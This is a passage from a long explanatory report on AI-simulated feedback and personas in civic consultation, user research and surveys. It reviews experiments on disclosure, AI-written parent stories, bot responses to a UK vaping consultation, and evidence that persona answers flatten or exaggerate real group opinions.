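| Did not believe in the teaching assistant (23 people) | −0.70 | −0.82 | −0.77 |

The believers spent nearly 16 minutes on each part of the tutorial, compared with just over 12 for people who knew their feedback came from AI. The difference narrowly missed the stricter significance threshold the researchers used because they were testing five outcomes, and the believers' code was not significantly longer or more complex. Separately, among people who knew the comments came from AI, those who waited a minute for them wrote more complex programs than those who waited five seconds, perhaps because the pause gave them time to think.

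People who realized the label was false did worse than those who knew from the start that they were dealing with AI. Of those who realized, 26% said they had skimmed the feedback, compared with 7 to 10% in the other groups. They also enjoyed the tutorial less than those who believed the label, and were less likely to say they would have worked just as hard without a reviewer. Morris and Maes suggest that a claim of human attention puts people off if it seems false, whereas an open AI label makes no such claim.

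Another explanation is that keen participants were more willing to believe in the teaching assistant and would have worked longer anyway. The researchers randomized the label but not the belief, and asked about belief only after the tutorial, when participants already knew how much they had enjoyed it. Believers and disbelievers were similar in age, sex, coding experience and opinions of AI, but the researchers couldn't rule out that the disbelievers were more suspicious or impatient by temperament. The two effects on time almost cancel out when weighted by group size. By that rough calculation, the teaching assistant group as a whole worked about as long as the people who knew the truth, as would be expected if the label had no effect.

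The label did not significantly affect how helpful people found the comments. Average ratings ranged from 4.1 to 4.4 out of 5 for the believers and the two AI groups. An organisation that only asked its staff whether simulated feedback was useful could therefore miss a change in how carefully they read it.

Learners getting advice on their own code are in a different position from an officer reading other people's opinions. Still, the experiment does not support presenting simulated comments as residents' letters, even if only results matter, because nearly half the participants recognised the pretence and the gain among the rest is uncertain.

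### Parents' stories before and after disclosure

A study of school planning comes much closer to the officer's position. In *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making*, Overney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) worked with a US school district of about 50,000 pupils on a highly controversial plan to redraw the boundaries that decide which school each child attends. The district had collected thousands of survey responses and about 170 hours of recorded meetings. The researchers selected 2,480 passages in which people described their experiences and used language models to combine them into short first-person stories.

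Each story combined details from several people's comments and attributed them all to one narrator, such as a parent. Numbered citations linked the story to the original comments. Team members read all 190 stories the system generated, dropped 66 and edited 44, and the district published the remaining 124 on its website.

These stories differ from most simulated feedback because they draw on what members of the constituency told the district, but their narrators don't exist. When one local father learned how the team had made the stories, he said, "we've just created an avatar parent".

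The researchers ran an experiment with 198 parents from elsewhere in the United States to find out how readers respond to different kinds of story. Each parent read four pieces about how greater diversity might affect schools, two hopeful and two worried. One group read lightly edited excerpts from real comments. The other three groups read AI-written stories, which emphasised experiences, opinions or both. The parents rated how much they respected and trusted the voices behind each piece. The researchers asked them whether they thought AI had written it only after they had given these ratings.

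Of the people who read the real excerpts, 28% wrongly thought AI had written them. The share who suspected AI was higher for the AI-generated stories, at 33% for those built on opinions, 39% for those built on experiences and 48% for the mixture.

The relationship between suspicion and trust was not straightforward. Parents trusted the experience stories more than the opinion stories (3.64 versus 3.26 out of 5). In a further analysis, they also trusted them more than the excerpts in real parents' own words. The most trusted pieces were therefore AI-written accounts of people's experiences, the kind of content whose value depends most on who is speaking.

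The researchers then revealed who had written the pieces and asked the parents how this changed their feelings. Many said it changed nothing, because the views were typical of what parents think. Others lost their regard for words they had valued a few minutes earlier. "I feel I have been scammed," wrote one reader of the experience stories. A reader of the mixed stories wrote, "I no longer value what I read." Some readers of the real excerpts said they found the voices more trustworthy once they knew the authors were human.

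This withdrawal was partly justified. A reader who had pictured one mother living through everything in a story was mistaken, and the disclosure corrected that. But the reader who felt scammed had concluded that these were "made up stories", when their material came from real comments by people in the district. The researchers had said that AI generated the stories but had only implied that the comments behind them were real, so an accurate disclosure about who wrote the text misled some readers about where its content came from.

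The study can't show how common this was, since the parents described their reactions but did not rate the stories again. Asking people how a disclosure changes their feelings may also encourage them to report a change.

Local people reacted more calmly. In interviews, 21 members of the district's community read two stories and then heard how the researchers had made them, including the number of comments and how people had checked the results. Most accepted the use of AI, and only five criticised it, in moderate terms. They may have accepted it because they got a fuller explanation, wanted to know what their neighbours thought, or were talking to a researcher instead of typing anonymous answers. They had also volunteered to give further feedback, so they may have been more interested than most residents.

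The local readers judged authenticity partly by familiarity, as the officer does. One staff member found a story authentic "if for nothing more than I've heard it before". Another reader had doubts because the same story could have come from any school district. Neither test shows whether a story reports its sources correctly. When team members checked 20 of the AI-written stories, they judged the voice believable in 97% of their ratings, but the citations correct in only 55%.

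### Readers who have to guess and readers who know

Akpinar and her colleagues compared people who knew how a text had been written with people who had to guess. Their 69 participants had a background in machine learning, and most held or were working towards a doctorate. They read research paper abstracts in three versions: the original from before ChatGPT, an AI-edited version, and one that AI had written from the full paper. The AI was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

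The 33 participants who had to guess were right about as often as chance. They identified only three of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts and mistook 20 for unaided human work. The other 36 participants knew which version they were reading.

On average, the informed readers agreed that the abstracts were trustworthy, while the guessers were closer to neutral. On a scale from −2 to +2, trust in the human-written abstracts was 0.38 among guessers and 0.78 among informed readers. For the edited abstracts it was 0.28 and 0.83. Trust in the abstracts that AI had written alone was almost the same in both groups, at 0.51 and 0.54. In this experiment, then, disclosure went with higher trust mainly when it revealed that a human had been involved. This is a narrower finding than Akpinar and colleagues' conclusion that openness itself may matter more for trust than whether AI was involved. The paper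 also reports no direct test of the gap between the two groups.

Participants then saw all three versions side by side and chose a favourite. In the informed group, 55% chose the AI-edited version, but the guessers had no clear favourite. Since both groups chose between the same kinds of text, the labels probably influenced the choice. Informed readers may have thought "written by a human and improved by AI" sounded like the best of both.

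The two groups also explained their judgements differently. The guessers looked for signs of authorship, such as odd phrasing, a conversational tone or, sometimes, technical language. The informed readers more often asked whether an abstract supported its claims with figures and explained what was new. Akpinar and colleagues describe this as a shift from "authenticity detectives" to "quality assessors".

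If disclosure has that effect on people reading public comments, it would correct their beliefs about who wrote the comments and also free their attention for the substance. But the researchers asked only one group to guess the author, so the request, rather than uncertainty about authorship, may have made people look for clues. A council that tells its staff to watch for AI-written letters could unintentionally distract them in the same way.

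### A label or the evidence behind it

Readers learn something about where feedback came from when it is labelled "AI-generated", but the label doesn't help them judge its substance. An alternative is to show the evidence for each statement. An officer reading a persona's remark about an alley could then see whether it came from a letter a trader wrote last year or had no support.

*PersonaCite* (Truss, 2026) describes an Adobe prototype that derives personas from real customers' posts on social media and other channels. When a designer asks a persona a question, the system searches the posts and instructs the language model to answer only from what it finds. If it finds too little, the persona declines to answer and explains that the data doesn't cover the topic. A summary of the conversation links each claim to the posts behind it.

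The refusals may be as useful as the citations. An ordinary persona answers every question, so readers can't tell whether a view is common among customers or invented. If the simulated hardware seller declined to comment on the ring road car park because no trader had ever mentioned it, the officer would know to ask real traders about it.

Truss developed the system over three months with feedback from 14 specialists in user research, product management, design and AI strategy. The specialists appreciated the citations and refusals, and also asked for confidence scores. One wanted to use the personas to manage a company's reputation but said, "I need to know that it's true". The specialists still worried that the model might slightly exaggerate the evidence, and that a few people's posts might be mistaken for a general pattern.

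The study recorded what these specialists thought of the system. Truss did not check whether the personas' answers were accurate, so the study can't show whether the specialists' trust rose only when they were. The study also didn't compare the system with the same personas under a plain AI label, so it can't show that evidence works better than a label.

The school stories show that citations can fail in two ways. They can be wrong, as many were in the team's check, and hardly anyone may look at them. Local people said in interviews that they valued the citations, and one found them more authentic than the stories, yet visitors opened a citation in only 12% of active sessions on the district's website. Another interviewee said, "nobody's gonna click on those". Citations can reassure people just by being there, and until someone opens a wrong citation, it reassures them as much as a correct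 one.

Even an accurate citation can show only that a real customer complained about a delivery, not how many other customers would say the same. Truss proposes a "provenance card" for each persona, listing where the posts came from, which model the system uses, how many people and messages the persona is based on, and which topics the data leaves out. Readers could then see if a persona was based on 12 angry posts. The persona would still represent only people who post about products, who may be unlike the customers who don't.

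### 90,835 responses about disposable vapes

In October 2023 the UK government opened a consultation on smoking and youth vaping, which included a proposal to restrict disposable vapes. The consultation received 118,756 responses in eight weeks, according to *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The health department flagged 90,835 of these, about 76%, as the work of bots and analysed the remaining 27,921.

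The department flagged these responses because of how they had arrived. They didn't follow the route that a person filling in the form by hand would have to take, and many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a small number of internet addresses. Nobody could have judged them by whether they sounded real, because they contained only multiple-choice answers, even though the form had 27 boxes for written comments.

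Excluding the flagged responses reversed the result of the UK's consultation on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) describes a *Tobacco Control* study by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, who obtained them through a freedom of information request. All but two of the 90,835 flagged entries answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Without the flagged entries, 79.6% of respondents supported the restrictions, but if the department had counted them, 81.3% would have appeared opposed.

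Maani and Gilmore could not verify the flagging because the department has not disclosed its exact methods and refused to release the technical data about each entry. The pattern in the answers makes coordination very likely, but doesn't by itself prove that no people were involved. For example, a campaign website that automatically forwarded its supporters' answers might leave some of the same traces. The study does not identify who sent the entries or why.

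Press reports went further and attributed the entries to AI. *Most responses to smoking bill consultation 'generated by AI bots'* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reported that "artificial intelligence bots" had created them, and The Guardian also referred to AI bots. The study does not establish what technology the senders used, and a short, ordinary program can tick the same three boxes thousands of times. The University of Bath's press release about the research, *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), refers only to bots and automated responses.

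The mistaken label does not affect the count, since an entry with no person behind it adds nothing to the number of people opposed, whatever program sent it. It does matter for how to protect the next consultation. These entries were easy to catch because they were crude, but a sender using a language model could fill in the written boxes too, with a different comment each time. However, Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos warned that every barrier against bots also makes it harder for real people to take part.

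If the flagging was correct, the department was right to ignore the entries, but the 79.6% still describes only the people who chose to answer. People aged 35 to 54 made up 48% of the individuals whose responses the department analysed, but only 26% of the population.

### What is left when the speaker is false

The flagged vape entries contained only votes, so once those were void there was nothing left to consider. Any tally that included Weiss's machine-written comments on Idaho's Medicaid plan was also worthless, as were the personal experiences the program had invented. But some of the comments also contained the claim that the change would create too much paperwork. The agency could investigate that claim even though no person had written it, by looking at the forms people would have to fill in and how long they would take.

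US agencies must answer significant comments no matter how few people send them. A campaign that inflates the number of comments therefore gains less than it would in a vote, as long as officials follow this rule and aren't swayed by volume. Volume can still affect officials indirectly, because someone has to sort through the comments to find the points they raise.

Real speakers can also lose part of their influence once readers know who they are. The UK consultation required respondents to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 did so. The government published a summary of their views but disregarded them when deciding its policy, citing an international treaty that obliges it to protect health policy from the industry's interests. Readers have good reason to distrust a tobacco company's reports about its own customers, or its estimate of how many people oppose a law.

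The case for ignoring the tobacco industry's arguments is weaker. Opponents of the plan to raise the smoking age warned that it would increase illegal sales, and respondents with industry links raised similar concerns. Because other people had made the same objection, the government could consider it without relying on the industry. But if only a tobacco company had noticed a flaw, a strict policy of disregarding the industry would have left it in place.

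The same distinction applies if the hardware seller's comment arrives by post as if it were a real letter but turns out to be machine-generated. The officer should subtract one from the number of objections and disregard the claim about lost customers, but still measure the alley.

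## Whether predictable feedback is more accurate

The officer expected a hardware seller to object to losing the cars, and the simulated seller did. Whether this confirms the officer's expectation, as it seems to, depends on how often the model would have produced the same objection if real hardware sellers thought otherwise. People use the word "predictable" for three different things, which tends to hide this question.

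### Repeatable, in character or expected

An answer can be predictable in three senses. The model may give it repeatedly, so if the hardware seller objects in twenty runs of the same prompt, she will probably object in the next. The answer may fit the persona, so that anyone who read her description could guess it. Or a particular reader may have expected the answer before seeing it. Only the third sense involves agreement with the reader. None of the three makes an answer accurate, which would require that real people in the persona's position say the same.

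Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared repeatable, in-character AI answers with those of real people. They built personas of 14,000 European Social Survey respondents, 500 from each of 28 countries, using 31 facts about each person, including 21 answers about personal values. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini then answered 15 attitude questions as each persona. The real respondents had already answered the same questions.

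People's answers were hard to predict from their profiles. The 31 facts in each profile explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, but 70% of the variation in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The simulated answers correlated at only 0.28 and 0.26 with those of the people the personas were based on. Some of that shortfall is unavoidable because the facts don't capture everything people think. Even a statistical model fitted to the human answers reached only 0.44, though both language models did clearly worse than that.

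Their answers often depended on whichever fact most resembled the question. When asked about personal responsibility for climate change, caring for nature accounted for 62% of the predictable part of GPT-5-mini's answers, compared with 25% for real people, for whom country mattered more. A reader will see nothing odd about a nature lover who feels strongly responsible for the climate.

Asking the model again doesn't help much, because the variation between repeated runs was only 12% of the variation among real people that their profiles didn't explain. Some answers were also consistently wrong. One in five real respondents said they had no interest at all in politics, but the model gave that answer only one time in a thousand.

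*Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) found a similar problem in a workplace questionnaire that 37 models answered in the role of real Lithuanian employees. The simulated answers tended to be too coherent and to vary too little. A statistical model trained on them and tested on real employees did worse on average than guessing the mean. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) found that giving models a persona with several attributes did not clearly improve their match to US survey data overall, and in many cases made it significantly worse.

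### When an expected answer is evidence

The expectations of a reader who knows the group can still count for something, and Bayes' rule shows how much. In its odds form, which also underlies the earlier calculation about accusations of AI authorship, it gives:

odds after an expected answer = odds before × (share of accurate answers the reader expects ÷ share of inaccurate answers the reader expects)

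Suppose, using invented numbers, that the officer starts out 60% confident that a simulated answer is accurate, which is odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. An officer who knows the traders well might expect 80% of the accurate answers and only 20% of the inaccurate ones. Getting an expected answer then multiplies the odds by four, to 6, and raises the officer's confidence to about 86%.

Now suppose the model's answers reflect a stereotype the officer also holds, that shopkeepers are hostile to change. The officer still expects 80% of the accurate answers, but also 70% of the inaccurate ones, because the model's mistakes often match the officer's assumptions. An expected answer now multiplies the odds that it is accurate by only 1.14, and the officer's confidence rises to about 63%.

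Confidence that an answer is accurate can even fall when the answer is expected. If the officer's picture of the street dates from before the cafés arrived, accurate answers might surprise the officer half the time, while 80% of the model's mistakes match the old picture. An expected answer would then lower confidence to about 48%.

| The officer's situation | Accurate answers expected | Inaccurate answers expected | Confidence after an expected answer | Confidence after a surprising answer |
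|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the traders well | 80% | 20% | 86% | 27% |
| Shares a stereotype with the model | 80% | 70% | 63% | 50% |
| Has an outdated picture that the model shares | 50% | 80% | 48% | 79% |

The officer who knows the traders and the one who shares the model's stereotype of them are equally good at predicting the model's accurate answers. They differ in how many of its mistakes they would also have predicted, and they can't find that number by reading more simulated comments. Either officer could estimate it using last year's roadworks, by writing down what they expect the traders to have said, running the simulation, and comparing both with the traders' real letters. If 16 of 40 simulated answers are wrong and the officer had written down 11 of those 16, the officer predicted about 70% of the model's mistakes.

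Reading more comments can also create false confidence. If the officer with the stereotype read ten expected comments and treated each as independent evidence, their confidence would rise from 60% to about 85%, even though one model wrote all ten.

### Statements that fit almost anyone

Some statements are so general that readers would expect them even from a poor simulation. Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024), in *Super-Intelligence or Superstition?*, tested how readily people believe such statements about themselves. The 238 participants gave their birth details, took a short personality test and played ten rounds of an investment game. They then read predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on astrology, their personality and an AI model's analysis. The researchers had prepared all the predictions in advance. Half the participants read that they were rational investors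 who would earn above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would earn less than average.

Favourable predictions attributed to AI scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity in the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree. Predictions attributed to astrology scored 0.66 points lower than those attributed to AI, although the core of the message was the same. Unfavourable predictions scored 1.19 points lower than favourable ones, whatever their supposed source.

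Lee and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is the Barnum effect, in which people accept vague, general statements as accurate descriptions of themselves. The other is belief bias, in which people judge an argument by whether they find its conclusion believable. The researchers didn't ask participants what they expected to read, so participants may have given bad news lower scores partly because they prefer compliments.

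Simulated feedback includes general statements such as "I'm all for improving the street, as long as it doesn't hurt business". The officer would expect this from both an accurate simulation and a poor one, so it barely changes their confidence in the simulation. A remark about getting sacks of cement to the ring road is a better test, because fewer kinds of shopkeeper could make it and someone who knows the trade could tell if it was wrong.

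### Trust without feedback

When people can't check whether an adviser is right, they tend to go by whether the adviser agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied how often advisers were right separately from how often they agreed with the participant. Without feedback, participants reported more trust in advisers who agreed with them more often, but not in those who were right more often, although both agreement and accuracy influenced how the advice affected their confidence. Agreement still had an effect when participants received objective feedback on the advisers' performance.

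In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) balanced how often an AI assistant agreed with students, so that agreement couldn't indicate whether the assistant was right. In the third of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics and probability. Some then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, while others got only a one-line hint. On the first four questions, the assistant argued for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In both cases, it agreed with the student's original answer on two of the four.

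The fifth was a question the student had answered correctly and with high confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many of the students who had a conversation switched to that answer.

| | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answer after each question | 67% | 21% |
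| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the difference between the two assistants was small enough to be due to chance. An earlier experiment also gave no feedback and ended with a question the students were unsure about. On that question, the assistant that had always been right persuaded 90% of them, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 89%. Reliance generally started high and fell only when people learned about mistakes.

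The students could spot some errors. Even without feedback, those who talked to the assistant resisted false claims more than true ones on the first four questions, which they felt sure about. But this didn't lead them to distrust the assistant. An officer who spots a silly remark about market day may likewise cross it out and still trust the other comments.

These questions were factual, with one right answer, and the researchers had instructed the assistant to persuade. A simulated shopkeeper doesn't argue with the officer, so the percentages don't apply to consultations. The need for feedback probably still applies, because the officer is even less likely to discover a mistake than students who knew some physics.

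### Clicking on the expected label

Researchers can more easily study whether a model makes the mistakes a reader would expect when they can count what real people do. In a first-click test, people see a picture of a web page or app and show where they would click to complete a task, such as activating a membership. *What Would GPT Click* (Kuric, Demcak and Krajcovic, 2026) used 12 such tests from different organisations, with 45 tasks and 3,431 participants. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 the same pictures and instructions, a description of the participants and a list of the places it could choose, and asked it to predict how the clicks would be distributed.

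The model's most popular choice matched people's in 71% of the tasks, but the distribution of clicks differed significantly in 53% of them. People clicked on an average of nine places per task, while the model chose about five. The model usually gave most of its clicks to a single item whose label was related to the wording of the task, whether or not people clicked there. One task mentioned a family only as background, and some simulated users then praised the page as "family-friendly", although it had nothing to do with families and no real participant described it that way.

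Three trial runs produced nearly the same measurements, so the clicks were repeatable. Personas that matched the real participants were no more accurate than nondescript ones. When the model played one person at a time, almost all of its personas chose the same item, and the distribution of choices differed from people's in 96% of the tasks. GPT-5.2 spread its clicks more widely but didn't match people significantly better.

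A designer chooses a label hoping that people will click on it. If a model picks items by matching words, it will tend to confirm that hope, even where real users click something else. Kuric and colleagues warn that the model may predict the designer's intention better than users' behaviour and so reinforce confirmation bias. The designer is then in the same position as the officer who shares the model's stereotype.

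The test may have encouraged word matching, because the model chose from a list of labelled items. The researchers used the list because the models couldn't locate items accurately in a picture. All three researchers have ties to UXtweak, whose platform runs such tests with real people and could lose business to simulations. A model that correctly predicts the most popular choice in 71% of tasks could help a designer who needs only that choice, if designers guess less accurately on their own.

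*Augur* (2026) reports more encouraging results for a tool that simulates public reactions to product and policy changes. Four AI judges compared its output with real reactions and found that it had anticipated between 67% and 90% of the concerns people raised. Many real concerns are obvious, so predictable feedback will often be accurate. But this measure doesn't account for concerns that the tool predicted and nobody raised. An experienced officer might also have listed the obvious concerns without the tool.

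### From a checked case to an unchecked one

The stadium team came to trust simulated emergencies after a simulated routine exit matched the real one, and the officer could move from the roadworks to the closure in the same way. A short calculation shows how far that trust should go:

confidence in the new answer = (chance that the cases are alike × accuracy if they are) + (chance that they aren't × accuracy if they aren't)

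Suppose the model got 85% of its answers about the roadworks right. The officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the closure is similar enough for the model to be equally accurate about it, and that otherwise the model would be right 40% of the time. The officer's confidence in an answer about the closure is then 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.40, or about 63%. Even if the model had got every answer about the roadworks right, that confidence would be only 70%. After one good match, the officer would gain more by finding out how the closure differs from the roadworks than by testing the model on the roadworks again.

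The simulation itself has to stay the same. According to *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026), results depend on the model, its version, the prompt and the settings, so researchers have to establish validity for each procedure and use. If the provider updates the model between the two tests, or the officer rewrites the persona to mention cafés, the match with the roadworks letters is evidence only about the earlier simulation.

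The two cases must also involve the same kind of question. A model that lists traders' complaints well may be poor at estimating how many traders share them, or who would move to another street. Whatever made the model right in the first case must also apply in the second. If it was right about the roadworks because blocked deliveries annoy every shop, that supports its predictions about deliveries after the closure, but gives little support to its predictions about whether café owners would gain customers.

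The officer's expectations may also become less reliable. An officer who has seen five sets of roadworks can probably tell a sensible complaint from a silly one. But the town has never had a permanent closure, so the same officer may be surprised by more of the accurate answers about one and expect more of the mistakes.

Finally, the earlier match is weak evidence if a bad simulation would have matched too. Almost any model will predict that traders complained about noise, dust and parking. A better test is whether the simulation also predicts the less obvious complaints in the letters when the letters were not in its prompt or training data.

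In Jones's third experiment, trust built on checked cases misled many students. Those who got feedback and had a helpful assistant had seen it answer correctly four times out of four. The researchers then assigned the assistant the wrong answer, though the conversations looked the same as before, and two-thirds of these students gave up a correct answer they had been almost certain of to follow it. Likewise, the officer would not see a silent model update.

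### Surprising answers

Feedback is most informative when it is both surprising and true. Suppose the simulated hardware seller says she would be glad to see the cars go, because she now sends most of her paint out by van and parked cars keep blocking the van. If real sellers of heavy goods feel the same, the council has misjudged one of the main objections to its plan. An accurate comment that the officer expected would have changed much less, because the plan already allows for it.

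Unexpected feedback is also the easiest to dismiss, partly for good reason. Suppose the officer thought there was a 10% chance that such traders would welcome the closure, and the model is twice as likely to write this comment if they would as if they wouldn't. The comment raises the chance to only 18%. Equally strong evidence for something the officer already thought 70% likely would raise that chance to 82%.

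A surprising claim can also damage trust in its source. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which people revised their view of a source's reliability based on how expected its claim was. That is sensible if they know the subject, but if they don't, they will trust a source less for being right about something unfamiliar and find its next surprising claim even easier to ignore.

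*Inspectable LLM-Simulated Participants for Qualitative Interview Rehearsal* describes Rehearsim, a system that let 21 researchers practise their interview questions on simulated participants played by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers often found the answers plausible but unsurprising, and unusually cooperative. One said the answers "covered everything" she wanted to hear, so she hardly wanted to ask follow-up questions. Nine worried that the simulation made interviewing too easy or left out realistic difficulties. An interviewer can miss that a question is vague if the participant always works out what it was meant to ask.

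When a surprising theme came up, one researcher disregarded it "because it is AI" and left her interview plan unchanged. Another wondered how she could tell whether she or the AI was wrong, and thought that telling the difference would be "basically impossible" in an unfamiliar field.

But a researcher can act on surprising feedback without believing it. When one researcher was studying why people use AI for some tasks and not others, the system suggested people who avoid AI, a group she would never have thought to recruit. She added them to her study, where real interviews could show what they think. The officer could similarly phone three shops that sell heavy goods, since an 18% chance of having misjudged a main objection easily justifies the calls.

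Simulations can also change what readers expect. One Rehearsim user thought she might go into real interviews with "preset themes", and another feared that a theme might later seem to recur because they had already seen it in a simulation. If the officer reads fifty simulated comments and finds the fifty-first familiar, the familiarity comes from the model. This is another reason to write down expectations before reading anything.

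Checking only the surprising comments would miss most of the mistakes. Suppose the officer who shares the model's stereotype reads 100 comments, of which 60 are accurate. On the earlier figures, 24 comments would be surprising, and 12 of those would be wrong. The other 28 mistakes would be among the 76 comments that looked as expected. If the officer also checked ten of those 76 at random, three or four would probably be wrong.

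## Whether a realistic persona reports what its group thinks

A random check of the expected comments would show the officer how many were wrong, but not how opinion on the street divides. Someone has to compare a whole set of personas with a survey to find that out. Researchers can do this without waiting for a street closure by giving personas questions that real people have already answered.

### Korean personas and two national surveys

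Jang and colleagues made this comparison with 640 personas from a public collection of fictional Koreans modelled on census data. Each persona had a written life story, and the set contained equal numbers of every combination of sex, age band, education and region. The personas chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions, four about the environment and four about the country's low birth rate. The human answers came from two national surveys, one of about 3,000 people on the environment and one of 2,800 on the birth rate. OpenAI's GPT-6-sol played the personas in the main test. The table shows five of the eight questions.

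| Position | Real people who chose it | Personas who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment first, even if growth slows | 68% | 90% |
| Stronger environmental penalties before voluntary efforts | 54% | 43% |
| Flexible work for parents before higher parental-leave pay | 61% | 100% |
| Tax benefits for families before cash support | 56% | 11% |
| Looser income limits on housing loans before special housing quotas for families | 53% | 98% |

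Across all questions and demographic groups, the personas' figures differed from the real ones by an average of 29 percentage points. The average gap for each group was between 21 and 40 points.

Personas with the wrong averages could still be useful if they showed which groups are keener than others. A council might only need to know that café owners like its plan more than hardware sellers do. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons of this kind. The personas got the direction right in 49 and backwards in 51, with ten ties, which is about what chance would produce. They did no better where the real groups differed by more than five points, with 14 right and 19 backwards out of 39. For example, personas aged 60 and over supported tougher environmental penalties less than any other age group, whereas real people of that age supported them slightly more than those under 30 did.

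The personas' answers were also too alike. In a further test, they answered three of the environmental questions in their original form, choosing their top two from eight or nine options. Two real people of the same sex, age band, education and region picked the same pair of options 4 to 8% of the time, compared with 46 to 47% for two personas matched the same way.

These results held up when the researchers used the original questionnaires, added a neutral option, made the model's answers more random or adjusted the mix of personas to match the survey. The average gap hardly changed, except with one rating format that widened it. Five other models were 23 to 31 points from the real answers on average, and none got the direction right in most of the 110 comparisons. A set of American personas did about as badly against US surveys.

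### What a fuller description adds

A life story makes a persona more convincing, but the Korean personas were no more accurate with one than with just four demographic facts. GPT-6-sol's answers differed from the survey by an average of 41 points with no persona, 39 when the model was told it was a Korean citizen, 30 with the four demographic facts, and 31 with the full life story.

The stories did change individual answers, sometimes a lot. Among personas given only demographic facts, 76% wanted the government to put renewable energy technology ahead of recycling technology, compared with 12% of those given life stories. The real figure was 51%, so adding the stories turned a 25-point overestimate into a 39-point underestimate.

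Digital twins test the value of detail more fairly than invented life stories do, because they are built from real people's answers. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used twins of people who had spent nearly two and a half hours answering more than 500 questions, including on their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. These people then took part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and the researchers gave the twins the same questions. The studies had 1,784 human participants and measured 164 outcomes.

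The researchers calculated accuracy from the distance between a person's answer and the twin's. If the person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each outcome, they also calculated the correlation across people between the two answers, which shows whether people who gave higher answers than others had twins who did the same.

| What the model knew about each person | Accuracy | Correlation |
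|---|---|---|
| All the earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.00 |

An accuracy of 75% is only 12 percentage points above the 63% that random answers reach. The full set of earlier answers barely improved accuracy over the 14 demographic facts alone, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

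The correlations are more encouraging. Knowing more about people helped the model predict who would answer higher than whom, and the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes, though weak. If answers followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that the twins put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That might help a researcher decide whom to interview first from a long list, but it is a poor basis for acting on a twin's prediction of any one person's opinion.

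The twins' average answers differed from the real averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues roughly estimate that a random sample of ten people would have come about as close, and an officer could telephone ten traders in an afternoon.

Earlier studies of twins reported much higher figures. One, which used two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people, put accuracy at 85% of the level people reach when they answer the same questions twice. That study also reported a much higher correlation, but calculated it across questions for each person instead of across people for each question. A twin can score well on that measure just by predicting that nearly everyone agrees with some statements and hardly anyone agrees with others. The measure doesn't require it to predict how one person differs from another, which is usually the reason for building a twin.

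### Flattened groups and exaggerated differences

Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson warned in 2025 that models standing in for human participants can "misportray and flatten identity groups". When a group is flattened, its simulated members give similar answers, however much the real members disagree. Bisbee (2024) reported an early example in *Synthetic replacements for human survey data*, in which ChatGPT personas rated 11 social and political groups. Their average ratings were close to those in a major US election survey, but the ratings varied less than real people's.

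Training could produce flattening in several ways. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of text, most of which doesn't state who wrote it. So what it learns about hardware sellers includes what other people write about them, and people describing a group tend to mention what they think is typical. Developers then train the model further on answers that human raters prefer, which may favour one sensible answer over the range that real people would give.

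The way a model picks its answers can also make a group look more uniform than it is. If the model estimates that 60% of café owners would favour the closure and always gives the most likely answer, every simulated café owner will favour it. This can't explain most of the error in the Korean study, though, because the average gap was the same when the researchers let the model sometimes choose less likely answers. Jang and colleagues did not test the other explanations.

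Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, argue that the main problem for attitudes linked to identity is exaggerated differences between groups, the opposite of flattening. They gave four models from Anthropic and Meta the demographic details of real respondents to two large surveys, one of Americans and one covering 63 countries. They then measured how much of the variation in answers was explained by characteristics such as political outlook. Political outlook explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers.

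Simulated feedback can easily exaggerate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. Suppose 60% of real café owners and 35% of real hardware sellers favour the street closure. If all the simulated café owners favour it and all the simulated hardware sellers oppose it, there is no disagreement left within either group, and the gap between the groups has grown from 25 percentage points to 100.

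Chen and colleagues also worked out how such errors would affect a team using simulated answers to find the group that feels most strongly about something. The models exaggerated the gaps between groups by a factor of two to four, and the team would have picked the wrong group in 50 to 72% of cases. Larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smallest one.

The researchers compared the models' predictions of individuals' answers with a simple table of how real people with the same characteristics usually answer. On the American survey, the best models matched the table but did not beat it. On the international one, when asked for a single answer, they were right 17 to 25% of the time, compared with 39% for the table. Making such a table requires survey data, which an organisation turning to personas may not have.

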